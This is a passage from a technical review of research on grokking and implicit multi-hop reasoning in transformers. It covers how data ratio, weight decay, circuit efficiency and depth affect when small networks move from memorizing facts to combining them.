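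Chang and colleagues allow for mechanisms other than coverage. One is *function property-based generalization*, in which a network uses a general property of an operation, such as the fact that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. The rules of ordering are properties of this kind, but they can't place Michelle on the scale if no comparison mentions her, so the network also has to retrieve her birth year from the bare statement. Using the same lookup for bare statements and for both people in a comparison fits better with their other mechanism, *shared-operator generalization*. Either explanation relies on more than pattern matching.

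### Do later studies agree?

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, repeated the contrast with a stricter split. They set aside a tenth of 1,000 entities, so the OOD entities appeared in no training comparison for any attribute. In Wang and colleagues' split, a person with one OOD fact still has about 18 ID facts that training can use in comparisons. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues also used a different task, in which the network had to name the person with the highest or lowest value in a group.

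A 12-layer network trained at φ = 12.6 on final answers only chose correctly for 91% of OOD groups of three, compared with 33% for random choice, but scored zero on two-hop questions about OOD entities. Its success at comparison therefore doesn't depend on having practised with the same people on other attributes. Patching again showed that the answer depended mainly on states in the earlier layers, though the answer became readable only gradually, towards the output.

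Parallel lookups are not always enough. Pengmei and colleagues also asked networks to sort people by an attribute. The question names everyone, so the network can look up all the values at once, but OOD accuracy was only 18% for three people and 4% for four. This is no better than guessing, since a random order is correct about 17% of the time (1/6) for three people and 4% (1/24) for four. When the networks wrote out the values first, they reached 92% and 83%. Sorting requires more work after the lookups, and this version also had about 100 possible values instead of about 20, so the upper layers had many more pairs to learn.

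Mamba, the architecture without attention, reportedly failed completely on out-of-distribution comparisons. The test used groups of five at φ = 3.6, where even the transformer trained only on final answers levelled off at around 25%, not far above the 20% expected by chance. The transformer's clear advantage came when both networks wrote out the values first, so the test provides little evidence about comparison within a single forward pass.

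#### The apparent contradiction

Allen-Zhu and Li seem to have found the opposite in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023. They first trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network on biographies of 100,000 invented people, until it could state nearly everyone's birth month and university major. They then fine-tuned it on comparisons between some of these people and tested it on 50,000 others. To compare majors, they invented a "luckiness" ranking of 100 subjects. The table shows the percentage of yes-or-no questions the network answered correctly.

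| Training condition | Later birth month? | Luckier major? |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 people, direct answers | 65.4 | 52.5 |
| 50,000 people, direct answers | 85.6 | 53.9 |
| 50,000 people, months or majors written out first | 99.0 | 99.6 |

In a larger version of the experiment, accuracy on comparing majors stayed close to chance even with 2.5 million training examples. That is about 250 examples for each of the 100 × 100 pairs of majors, not far below the 324 per pair in Wang and colleagues' task, so a shortage of examples per pair is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies.

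The order of training is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues mixed facts and comparisons from the start and kept training long after the network had fitted both. This favored retrieving values early enough for later layers to compare them. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained the network only to state facts, then fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. If the network had learned to retrieve a major only shortly before the output, few layers would remain for the comparison.

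The results on questions about a single person fit this explanation. The network had to classify a person's major into one of five groups, which requires only one stored fact. After training on 50,000 people, it reached 31.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. The network therefore had trouble processing a fact after retrieving it, even when it didn't have to combine two facts. Training facts and comparisons together on the same biographies would test whether the order of training causes this difficulty.

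### Comparing people whose values were never stated

Wang and colleagues also designed a harder version that removes the OOD atomic facts from training. The network can learn about the missing values only from comparisons with people whose values are ID facts. In the test, it must compare two people whose values are both missing.

Suppose training never gives Angela's or Michelle's birth year. It does contain these four facts:

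- Angela was born earlier than Tim.
- Tim was born in 1960.
- Barack was born in 1961.
- Barack was born earlier than Michelle.

Together, these facts imply that Angela was born before Michelle. Someone working this out from a list would have to find Tim and Barack, the two linking people, among many irrelevant facts. Each person in a test question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each linking person in more than 900.

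The training set had 18,000 atomic facts, 437,000 comparisons between people with ID values, and 108,000 comparisons between an ID and a missing value. After long training, the network answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Wang and colleagues gave the same facts as English text to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading commercial models in 2024. The prompt contained either all the facts about one attribute, about 28,200 on average, or a selection of about 5,400 sufficient to find the answer. The full set for an attribute was too long for GPT-4-Turbo.

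| Model | Facts in the prompt | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | selection | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | all | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | selection | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Gemini's scores with written reasoning were below chance mainly because it often concluded that the facts didn't determine an answer. It did so in 70.7% of cases with the full set, and Wang and colleagues counted these responses as wrong.

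These scores are for models from 2024, and newer models appear to have no published results on the same task. A model that can run code could solve it with a short program. The comparison was also uneven because the small network had trained on the facts many times, while the commercial models processed them once.

#### Why the network doesn't need to search

The small network didn't have to find Tim and Barack when it answered, because it had already worked out most of the missing values during training and could compare them like any others. Wang and colleagues found the same circuit as in the easier task, and the network gave most of the missing values correctly when they asked for them directly.

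The training data contain enough information to infer the missing values. Each missing value appears in about 108,000 / 2,000 = 54 training comparisons with people whose values are known. One comparison in 20 should give "same", so the chance that at least one of the 54 does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 94%. One "same" result determines the missing value exactly, and the other comparisons narrow it down.

Simple substitution would not be precise enough. Two people born a year apart give the same result when compared with anyone born in neither year, which is 90% of people. Two people with missing values also share, on average, only about 54 × 54 / 1,800 ≈ 1.6 training comparisons with the same third person in the same position. Agreement in so few comparisons can't distinguish neighbouring years, yet a third of the test questions had the answer "same". The network must have used the order of the values,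 which counts against pattern matching as a complete explanation.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, studied how a network can learn positions on a scale from comparisons alone. A one-layer transformer learned the order of 10 to 20 items from comparisons between neighbours, then correctly compared items further apart. Its item embeddings lay roughly along a line, in the right order. Singh explains this with a simplified model:

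1. Give item *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and let the network compare items by their scores.
2. To get every neighbouring pair right by a margin γ, the scores must satisfy *s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ ≥ γ.
3. Weight decay favours small embeddings, so it favours the scores with the smallest sum of squares. These are evenly spaced, exactly γ apart.
4. Items *i* and *j* then differ by |*i* − *j*|γ, so distant pairs are easier to tell apart than neighbours.

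The network was indeed more confident about distant pairs. If it had worked through the items between them one by one, distant pairs should have been harder. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) also reports higher accuracy on distant pairs after training on neighbours alone. Singh's evidence is correlational. The ability was also temporary, and because accuracy on distant pairs declined with further training, the reported results come from the point where it was highest.

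## Why generalization comes long after memorization

There are two competing explanations for the delay. Wang and colleagues favour the view that the network first stores every training answer separately and much later replaces this store with a circuit that combines facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* argues that a pathway for combining facts exists from early on, and that the network needs the extra time to gradually connect more facts to it.

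### Why training would abandon a solution that works

The replacement account comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, who studied arithmetic rather than stored facts. They expect grokking under three conditions:

1. A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both fit the training set.
2. The generalizing circuit is more *efficient*, meaning it produces equally high scores for the correct answers with smaller weights.
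3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

*L* = *L*answers + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

Here θ is the vector of all weights, ‖θ‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still reduce *L*answers by raising the scores of the correct answers. This normally takes larger weights, so the penalty grows. The more efficient circuit produces the same scores with a lower penalty, so training gradually shifts weight to it.

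Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength. Generalization came late when all three conditions held. It never came when they made the generalizing table less efficient, and it came without delay when both tables learned equally fast.

They also trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the general method did not. For small training sets, memorizing should therefore need smaller weights than the general method. To test this, they took a network that had mastered the full addition table and continued training it on a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, the network lost its ability to answer the remaining questions. The strength of weight decay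 had almost no effect on this size. It is hard to explain why a network would replace a general method with memorized answers unless the two compete.

### The storage count

Wang and colleagues apply the same argument to facts, counting stored facts instead of measuring the size of the weights. In the standard dataset, a memorizing network stores 40,000 + 38,000φ facts, while the generalizing circuit stores at most two copies of the atomic facts, or roughly 80,000.

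| φ | Facts stored by memorizing | Generalizing circuit, at most | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 176,800 | 80,000 | 2.2 times |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | 80,000 | 3.9 times |
| 18 | 724,000 | 80,000 | 9 times |

The growing advantage would explain why networks generalize sooner at higher ratios. If the argument is right, stronger weight decay should also shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues confirmed this at φ = 9.0, where the network generalized sooner with stronger decay and later with weaker decay.

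A rough calculation shows why the delay could be so long. At each step, the optimizer multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, before adding the update from the loss. In the experiment, η was 0.0001 and λ was 0.1, so each step removes one part in 100,000. If the learning rate stays constant, a weight that no longer helps to reduce the loss takes 100,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. Decay alone has removed only about 13% of such a weight after 14,000 steps, when the network fits the training set. Less than 0.1% of the weight is left after 700,000 steps, when the network has nearly mastered held-out II questions.

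*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) supports this dependence with transformers trained at 42 × 45 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Among the networks that grokked, the time to reach 80% accuracy on held-out examples was proportional to 1/(ηλ). Networks with very weak decay only memorized, and those with very strong decay failed to learn.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues repeated their patching experiments on the same 300 training questions throughout training. They describe two changes between the point where the network fits the training set and the point where it generalizes:

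- The layer 5 state at "wife", which represents Michelle, has very little influence on the answer at first and a strong influence later.
- The layer 5 state at "birth year" increasingly represents the relation "birth year" itself. Wang and colleagues measured this with the reciprocal rank of the correct token in the logit lens, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on.

Throughout the delay between memorization and generalization, the logit lens decodes "Michelle" from the hidden state at the token "wife". Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower half of the circuit is already in place and that the upper half forms during the delay. Until the upper half forms, the network probably links the three input tokens directly to the answer.

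The first step exists from the start, so training partly fills in what is missing. It also replaces an existing route, because by the end the model answers the same training questions in a different way. The patching results changed smoothly, but they are averages over 300 questions, so the new route could have grown evenly or appeared suddenly for individual questions at different times. Ye and colleagues found that questions became answerable earlier when training had used their second fact more often as a second step, so the timing seems to vary between facts.

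The bridge state's weak influence early in training is also ambiguous. A memorized answer could hide a second route that already works, because the network would still output that answer even after the bridge state is patched. Low accuracy on held-out questions doesn't fully rule this out, since a memorizing circuit can give confident wrong answers to new questions and outweigh a correct but weaker signal.

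### Why counting facts is only a proxy

Weight decay penalizes large weights, and their size is only loosely related to the number of facts they store. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities and relations. A one-layer network could memorize all the facts with hidden states of 6 numbers when there were 9,216 entities and one relation, but it needed about 46 numbers when there were 144 entities and 64 relations.

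By their fitted curve for datasets with three relations, a fourfold increase in facts, from 12,480 to 49,920, requires only about 50% more weights outside the embedding table. An advantage of 3.9 times in stored facts could therefore correspond to a much smaller advantage in weights, although the curve may not hold for a fixed vocabulary like that of the standard two-hop dataset.

The count also leaves out the storage needed for the part of the circuit that combines facts. Each extra copy of a fact in the upper layers is used to answer at least one training question, so by this count, combining facts never takes more storage than memorizing the answers. Varma and colleagues, by contrast, found that memorizing was more efficient for small training sets. Wang and colleagues argue that the rest of the circuit matters little once there are many facts, which is plausible for 40,000 facts but does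 not hold for every dataset.

Training also doesn't always find the solution that needs less storage. The small networks that Johnston and colleagues trained on only four relations per person got stuck memorizing. With ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, improving one two-hop answer reduced the total loss 10/4 = 2.5 times as much as improving one one-hop answer. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the networks therefore filled their capacity with two-hop answers first. To learn the single facts, the networks would then have had to lose some of those answers, which would have raised the loss before it could fall.

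Basareh and colleagues found that networks can save space when facts follow from one another. One of their datasets had three relations, and the third always combined the other two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, memorizing this dataset took a smaller network than memorizing the same number of unrelated facts. The saving appeared only when they tuned weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well as the learning rate and batch size. Weight decay may therefore have helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The networks also had only one layer, so they may have saved space differently from Wang and colleagues' circuit.

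### Is weight decay necessary?

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because networks can grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) presents a stronger challenge, because its networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay and their total weight norm kept rising as they generalized.

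This result shows that grokking requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights. It doesn't show that the generalizing circuit was less efficient, because a circuit is more efficient if it needs smaller weights to produce the same scores. Without weight decay, a network can keep raising its scores, which makes its weights grow even if it uses the more efficient circuit. A fair test would compare the two circuits' weights at equal scores.

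In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) tested the effect of weight decay's timing on a two-layer transformer trained to apply two permutations in sequence to one of 16 symbols. The training data covered 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of eight permutations. Ali switched weight decay on for only part of the 20,000 training steps and adjusted its strength so that strength × duration was always the same.

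| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| All 20,000, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Early weight decay made no difference, which fits the replacement account because memorization can resume if decay stops before the network has settled on a solution. Decay in the last quarter of training still raised accuracy to 74%, so it seems able to displace even a long-established memorized solution.

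Ali also reports a sharp boundary near the start of training. Delaying a 5,000-step window by 400 steps raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. Ali attributes the jump to the first few hundred steps, but the delay also moved the end of the window from step 5,000 to step 5,400. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

To explain why combining is slow to learn, Ali analyses a simplified network in which memorizing needs one set of weights and combining needs the product of two. If both sets in the product start near zero, each receives a weak training signal until the other has grown. With initial weights of scale γ, the product grows at a rate proportional to γ², while the memorizing weights grow at a rate that doesn't depend on γ. The simplified network can't represent the composition of arbitrary permutations, so the analysis illustrates a possible cause of the delay but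 doesn't derive it for the actual task.

The argument applies only partly to stored facts, because bare statements train the first step directly. The slow part would be learning to connect fetching the bridge with looking up the second fact. Ali's timing effect also didn't appear in modular arithmetic, where models generalized five times sooner with constant weight decay than with weight decay applied only during a limited window.

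### Are there really two separate circuits?

*Reason to Rote* (2025) finds that memorizing and combining use overlapping parts of the network. The replacement account would be simpler if they used separate parts. The paper's models learned from two-hop questions, some of which had wrong answers that the models could only memorize. Removing the bridge entity from the hidden states made the models less likely to produce these wrong answers, even though the wrong answers don't follow from the bridge. Memorization in these models therefore relied partly on the same intermediate result as generalization. That would make a gradual change easier, since a network could keep the bridge and change only what later layers do with it.

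Longer training doesn't always favour the general solution either. Zhang and Chen trained a looped transformer that passes the bridge to its second loop as a token embedding. Under the next-token loss, its average OOD accuracy peaked at 78% and ended at 49%, although the model still recalled the atomic facts perfectly. Changing the weight decay alone did not prevent the decline. If weight decay reliably moved a network towards the solution that needs the least storage, a network that had already learned to combine OOD facts should have kept this ability.

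### The case for gradual filling-in

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* questions whether grokking creates a new way of reasoning at all. The study uses a transformer that shares weights between layers, trained on the standard facts at φ = 18. Its test questions combine two OOD facts, and learning to answer them took three stages:

1. By about 100,000 steps, the network fits the training set.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens begins to find the correct bridge in the middle layers for OO questions.
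3. The network then learns to use this bridge to find the answer, and its performance stabilizes after 1 million steps.

A second network received additional training questions that paired each OOD fact needed for the test with an ID fact, once with the OOD fact as the first step and once as the second. It was not trained on the OO test questions. Within 300,000 steps, whenever it answered an OO question correctly, the bridge was readable in its middle layers, as in the network that had trained for much longer. The study concludes that the pathway forms early for ID facts and that the long delay is the time the network needs to connect the OOD facts to it.

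A third network received only the additional questions in which OOD facts were the second step. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but its correct answers did not come with a readable bridge. This network generalized late without a generalizing circuit, and the study calls it "fake grokked." The second network had the circuit without a long delay, so the study argues that late generalization and the circuit can occur independently.

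#### Learning new facts

The study then fine-tuned these networks on 2,000 new atomic facts. To prevent forgetting, the fine-tuning data also contained 8,000 of the old ID facts and the two-hop questions that follow from them. No two-hop training question used a new fact.

| Network before fine-tuning | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| Long training, no additional questions | often succeeds at once | fails, although the bridge is readable |
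| Additional questions for both steps | same pattern | same pattern |
| Additional questions for the second step only | fails | fails |

Even the successful networks needed another long period of training, or much more data that combined the new facts, before they could use a new fact as a second step. This is the strongest evidence for filling-in. If a network had replaced memorization with a general procedure, it should have been able to apply that procedure to any fact it could recall, especially since shared weights make a second copy of each fact unnecessary.

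The failure of the "fake grokked" network is stronger evidence than its missing bridge entity, because the logit lens can miss a bridge entity that the network represents in another form. The fine-tuning results show that the network behaved differently.

#### Does the comparison apply to a standard transformer?

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* restricts its conclusions to networks with shared weights. A standard transformer never reaches the third stage on OO questions, so it can't show the delay that the study measures. The two accounts therefore partly explain different events. Wang and colleagues explain why a standard network takes so long to answer held-out II questions, while *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* explains why a network with shared weights takes even longer to answer OO questions.

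The storage argument doesn't easily explain the second delay. Training contains no two-hop questions with OOD facts, so the network has no memorized answers to replace. It already stores the OOD facts, and with shared weights it could use them in both steps. Gradual filling-in is the more natural explanation for this delay, but that is little evidence of what happens to memorized answers in a standard network.

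At φ = 18, Wang and colleagues' standard network reached 96.7% accuracy on held-out II questions before it had fully fitted the training set. They chose this high ratio to speed up generalization, and they acknowledge that ID generalization can come this early. A network at the end of its first stage may therefore already combine ID facts, so finding the same path in early and late networks doesn't show that a memorizing network uses that path too. Testing this would require a network trained at a lower ratio, such as 7.2, that has memorized the training set but still fails on held-out II questions.

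Even then, the logit lens would not be enough, because Ye and colleagues found that a bridge entity can be readable in a network long before the network uses it.

### The measurement that would decide

The most informative experiment would disable each route separately at many points during training. In a standard transformer at φ = 7.2, the position of "birth year" can collect information about Barack and "wife" directly in layers 1 to 5, which would support a memorized answer. In layers 6 to 8, it can fetch Michelle from the position of "wife". Researchers could block attention from "birth year" to the earlier tokens in one group of layers at a time and measure accuracy on training questions and held-out II questions.

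If replacement explains the delay, blocking the lower layers early in training should stop the model from answering training questions correctly, while blocking the upper layers should do little damage. Later in training, this pattern should reverse. Stronger weight decay should make the reversal happen earlier, and held-out accuracy should rise as the reversal happens.

If the pathway exists from the start, blocking the upper layers early in training should damage many training answers. The network should then learn to answer held-out questions one group at a time, with the questions in each group sharing a second fact, whether or not it has lost its memorized answers. If memorization is hiding a working pathway, blocking the lower layers early in training would make the network better at held-out questions, because the wrong memorized answers would no longer outweigh the correct ones.

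## Ratio, size or coverage: which property of the data decides

How long a network takes to generalize depends on its training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to φ, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, rather than to the number of training examples. Their experiments are evidence against size as the explanation, but two other properties of the data increase with φ and could have the same effect.

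### Changing the ratio and changing the world

In one series of runs, Wang and colleagues kept the world at 2,000 entities and changed only the number of inferred facts in training. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the conference version of the same paper, plots results for ratios of 3.6, 5.4, 7.2, 9.0, 12.6 and 18.0. Every network fitted its training set within 25,000 steps. Accuracy on held-out II questions rose sooner at higher ratios, and at a ratio of 18.0 it reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training set. Accuracy on OO questions stayed at zero throughout.

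In another series of experiments, φ stayed at 9.0 while the number of entities increased from 2,000 to 5,000 and then 10,000. The training set grew fivefold, from 382,000 to 1,910,000 examples, but the gap between the training and test curves hardly changed when both were plotted against passes through the data. The result was the same at other ratios.

These results conflict with the hypothesis of a *critical data size*, below which a network only memorizes and above which it eventually generalizes, with more data shortening the delay. The reasoning comes from tasks such as modular addition, where extra examples add only to what a memorizing network must store. When the task depends on stored facts, a larger world also means more facts for the general method to store. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a critical data *distribution*, with φ as the main example.

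The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because an addition table has a fixed number of entries and adding examples always increases the share of them that the network has seen. Raising φ in a world of 2,000 entities also increases both the number of examples and the share seen, and it shortens the delay as the older hypothesis predicts. Only the series with more entities separates the effect of size from the effects of the other properties.

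The results in that series also depend on whether one measures time in passes over the data or in steps. A pass takes about 750 steps with 2,000 entities and about 3,700 with 10,000, so a delay that lasts the same number of passes takes about five times as many steps with the larger set. If the delay were simply the time weight decay needs to shrink unused weights, it should have stayed constant in steps.

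### What rises together with φ

Suppose every entity has *d* outgoing facts, a fraction *p* of all facts is ID, and there are *A* ID facts in total.

1. An ID fact leads to a bridge entity with *pd* ID facts on average, so there are *A* × *pd* ID chains.
2. Training contains φ*A* inferred facts, so the share of ID chains in training is φ*A* / (*A* × *pd*) = φ / (*pd*).
3. Every inferred fact uses one ID fact as its second step, so the average ID fact serves as a second step φ*A* / *A* = φ times.

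In the standard dataset, *pd* = 0.95 × 20 = 19. The table also gives the average number of training contexts that two routes to the same bridge have in common. This number, *pd* times the square of the share, is what matters in the pattern-matching view.

| φ | Share of ID chains in training | Second-step uses per ID fact | Contexts shared by two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 19% | 3.6 | 0.7 |
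| 5.4 | 28% | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| 9.0 | 47% | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 12.6 | 66% | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| 18.0 | 95% | 18.0 | 17.1 |

Raising φ increases all of these quantities. Enlarging the world left them unchanged because none of them depends on the number of entities. The two series therefore can't show which quantity shortens the delay. The calculation also helps interpret the result at φ = 18, where training had already paired the average ID fact with 18 of its 19 possible continuations.

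Changing the number of facts per entity would help separate the effect of how often each fact is used from the effect of the share of chains covered in training. A world of 1,000 entities with 40 facts each still has 40,000 atomic facts. At φ = 7.2, each ID fact would serve as a second step 7.2 times, as in the standard dataset, but training would cover only 19% of the ID chains. At φ = 14.4, the share would return to 38% and the number of uses would double. The network trained at φ = 7.2 should generalize about as fast as the standard one if the number of uses matters, while the network trained at φ = 14.4 should do so if the share matters.

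Existing results suggest that the number of times each fact is used in training matters more than the share of possible questions included. In the two-hop task of Chang and colleagues, every token can follow every beginning, so a larger vocabulary also gives each entity more continuations. The training data their networks needed grew roughly as *n*^2.26, where *n* is the number of tokens. There are *n*³ possible questions and *n*² facts for each step. As *n* rose from 50 to 200, the share of questions needed therefore fell by almost two thirds, while the uses needed per fact rose by only about 40%.

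The average number of uses is also only part of the explanation. Ye and colleagues found the frequency effect within a single network, at a single φ, so at least part of the effect depends on the individual fact.

### A sparser graph

In the two-graph dataset that Zhang and Chen use, *pd* is 10 instead of 19, so their main setting of φ = 2 covers 20% of the ID chains. They also tried φ = 4, which covers 40%.

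Their plain looped transformer failed on OOD questions at both ratios. Kohli and colleagues' looped transformer learned such questions at φ = 7.2, with a nearly identical share of 38%. (Zhang and Chen give this ratio as about 6.8 because they divide by all 40,000 atomic facts, not only the ID facts.) The different outcomes again suggest that the share is not decisive, though the two datasets also differ in what counts as OOD.

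Accuracy on held-out ID questions varied widely between runs with the same ratio, share and number of uses. In Zhang and Chen's runs at φ = 2, the plain looped transformer, a standard eight-layer transformer and DiscoLoop all stayed below 32%. Fu and colleagues had reached 71.1% with a plain looped transformer on the same kind of graphs after the same 3,000 epochs. One of Zhang and Chen's looped designs, which passes the bridge on as a token embedding, reached 100%. The sentence format and the network must therefore account for the differences.

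### Is there a minimum ratio?

Wang and colleagues report that φ correlates strongly with the speed of generalization, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* interprets their result the same way. They do not report a threshold, a lowest φ at which a network can grok, although the ratios they tested can look like evidence of one.

Wang and colleagues tested no ratio below 3.6 in their main experiment and none below 5.4 with larger networks, so they did not show that networks fail below either ratio. Their runs also lasted 96 hours at most, so a network that had not generalized by the end might have done so later. Zhang and Chen reached perfect ID accuracy at φ = 2, so 3.6 cannot be the minimum for all architectures and graphs.

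A particular graph and network could still have a minimum ratio. The pattern-matching view predicts one, because substitution requires enough shared contexts. Suppose a network needs two. In the standard dataset at φ = 3.6, the average ID fact has about 19 other facts that lead to the same bridge, and about 2.8 of them share at least two contexts with it. In Zhang and Chen's graph at φ = 2, only about 0.6 do, so most substitutions would be impossible. This fits the low ID accuracy of the three weaker networks. The network that reached 100% must have needed only one shared context or combined the facts in another way.

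### Questions with three and four hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training data longer chains require. They arranged invented people in five layers and linked each person to people in the next layer through relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". They built two such worlds, one with 500 people and 20 relations and the other with 250 people and 10 relations. Every question starts from someone in the bottom layer.

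The training text contained a profile of every person and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". Yao and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from scratch on every token, for 20,000 steps in most runs and 40,000 for four-hop questions in the larger world. Because the people are arranged in layers, a given fact is always used at the same step of a question. The held-out questions therefore resemble II questions, since they combine familiar facts in familiar positions.

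For two-hop questions, they trained on half of all possible questions in the larger world and 80% in the smaller one. For longer questions, they used up to 100 times as much data. The table shows the smallest amount they tried that gave more than 80% accuracy, with the resulting share of possible questions and number of uses per fact.

| World | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share | Uses per fact |
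|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% | 8 |
| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% | 40 |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% | 160 |
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 10 |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 100 |
| Larger | 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 1,000 |

In the larger world, accuracy jumped from 6.3% with 1 million four-hop questions to 100% with 2 million.

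Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data required grows exponentially with the number of hops. The growth is steep, but they tested only three chain lengths and a few widely spaced amounts of data, and they didn't look for the minimum for two-hop questions. The requirement also grows more slowly than the number of possible questions, so the share of possible questions needed for training falls with each hop, while the number of times each fact is used rises sharply. Neither number can therefore serve as a fixed requirement across chain lengths.

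To explain the growth, they limited how many relations could appear in the first two steps of four-hop questions. With one relation in each of these steps, 20,000 training questions were enough, and the requirement rose quickly as they allowed more. They infer that the number of relation combinations drives the growth, not the number of facts in a chain. But fixing the first two relations also effectively shortens the chain. If every question begins with the instructor's instructor, the network can learn a direct link from each of the 100 starting people to the person two steps away.

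#### Depth

Patching showed that the network looks up the people in a four-hop chain one after another. Replacing information about the first person had its strongest effect in layer 1, while replacing information about the second had its effect mainly in layers 2 and 3. These lookups all happen at the last token, because the relations come before the starting person in the question.

If each lookup needs its own layers, longer chains should need deeper networks. Yao and colleagues tested this in the smaller world, using the amounts of data that had been enough for a 12-layer network.

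| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

They also prove a lower bound on depth, assuming that the starting person doesn't affect where the network directs its attention. The proof treats the network as a channel between someone who knows only the relations and someone who knows only the starting person:

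1. The network processes the relations before it reaches the starting person. Only the last four tokens can combine the two.
2. In each of *L* layers, each of *H* attention heads passes at most one vector from the relations to each of these four tokens. If a vector has *d* numbers of *p* bits each, the total is at most 4*LHpd* bits.
3. These bits must be enough to answer the question for any starting person. They must therefore distinguish every function that a sequence of *k* relations can produce.
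4. For some sets of relations, the number of different functions is at least (3/2)^*k*. Distinguishing them takes more than *k*/2 bits.
5. So 4*LHpd* ≥ *k*/2, which gives *L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*).

The bound grows linearly with the number of hops but is far too weak to explain the table. With 16-bit numbers, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, 8*pdH* is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The evidence that three or four hops need extra layers comes from the experiments.

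#### The order of the examples

Yao and colleagues reduced the data requirement with a *curriculum*, which starts with two-hop questions and adds longer ones in stages. In the larger world, the network then needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. It also trained on 132,000 shorter questions, so the total fell by a factor of about nine. The data requirement still grew with the number of hops, to twice the base amount for three-hop questions and five times for four-hop questions.

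Mixing the same shorter questions into training from the start helped only modestly, and four-hop questions still required 2 million examples. The ratio, size and coverage of a dataset therefore don't fully determine what a network learns from it. Patching at different stages of training indicated that the curriculum first produced a circuit for the early steps, which later stages extended. Each stage also restarted the learning-rate schedule, which may have contributed to the improvement.

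### Does a larger network need less data?

In Yao and colleagues' smaller world, networks with up to about 770 million parameters needed as many training questions as the original network. Wang and colleagues' larger networks differed from their standard one only in speed. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger networks can even do worse.

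In a different task, a network has to fill in missing facts. It trains on individual facts, some of which follow from others by rules. For example, a place may lie in the same country as its neighbour. The network must then choose a missing fact's object from ten options. The question doesn't include the intermediate relations, so the network has to learn which chains of facts imply which conclusions.

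Wang, Tan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on about 310,000 facts from Freebase, a public knowledge base. Larger networks always fitted the training facts better, but the loss on the missing facts after long training first fell and then rose with network size. The researchers attribute the rise to overfitting and point out that larger networks can match the best result if training stops in time.

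Their networks trained without weight decay, whereas Wang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used it. In the runs on synthetic graphs, 10,000 steps also made only about 100 passes through 100,000 facts, while networks in the standard two-hop experiment took more than 1,000 passes to generalize fully. The larger networks may therefore have been in a memorization phase that longer training with weight decay would have ended.

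The smallest network that achieves the best result grows with what Wang, Tan and colleagues call *graph search entropy*:

*H*(*G*) = *N* (log λ + *H*ʳ)

Here *N* is the number of entities, log λ measures how many ways a random walk through the graph can continue at each step, and *H*ʳ measures the uncertainty about which relation the walk will follow. A straight line fits the results fairly well (*R*² = 0.85), with about 124 parameters for each bit of entropy, or 0.008 bits per parameter. This is far below the estimate of 2 bits per parameter for stored facts, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because graph search entropy describes how hard a graph is to explore, not how much information its facts contain.

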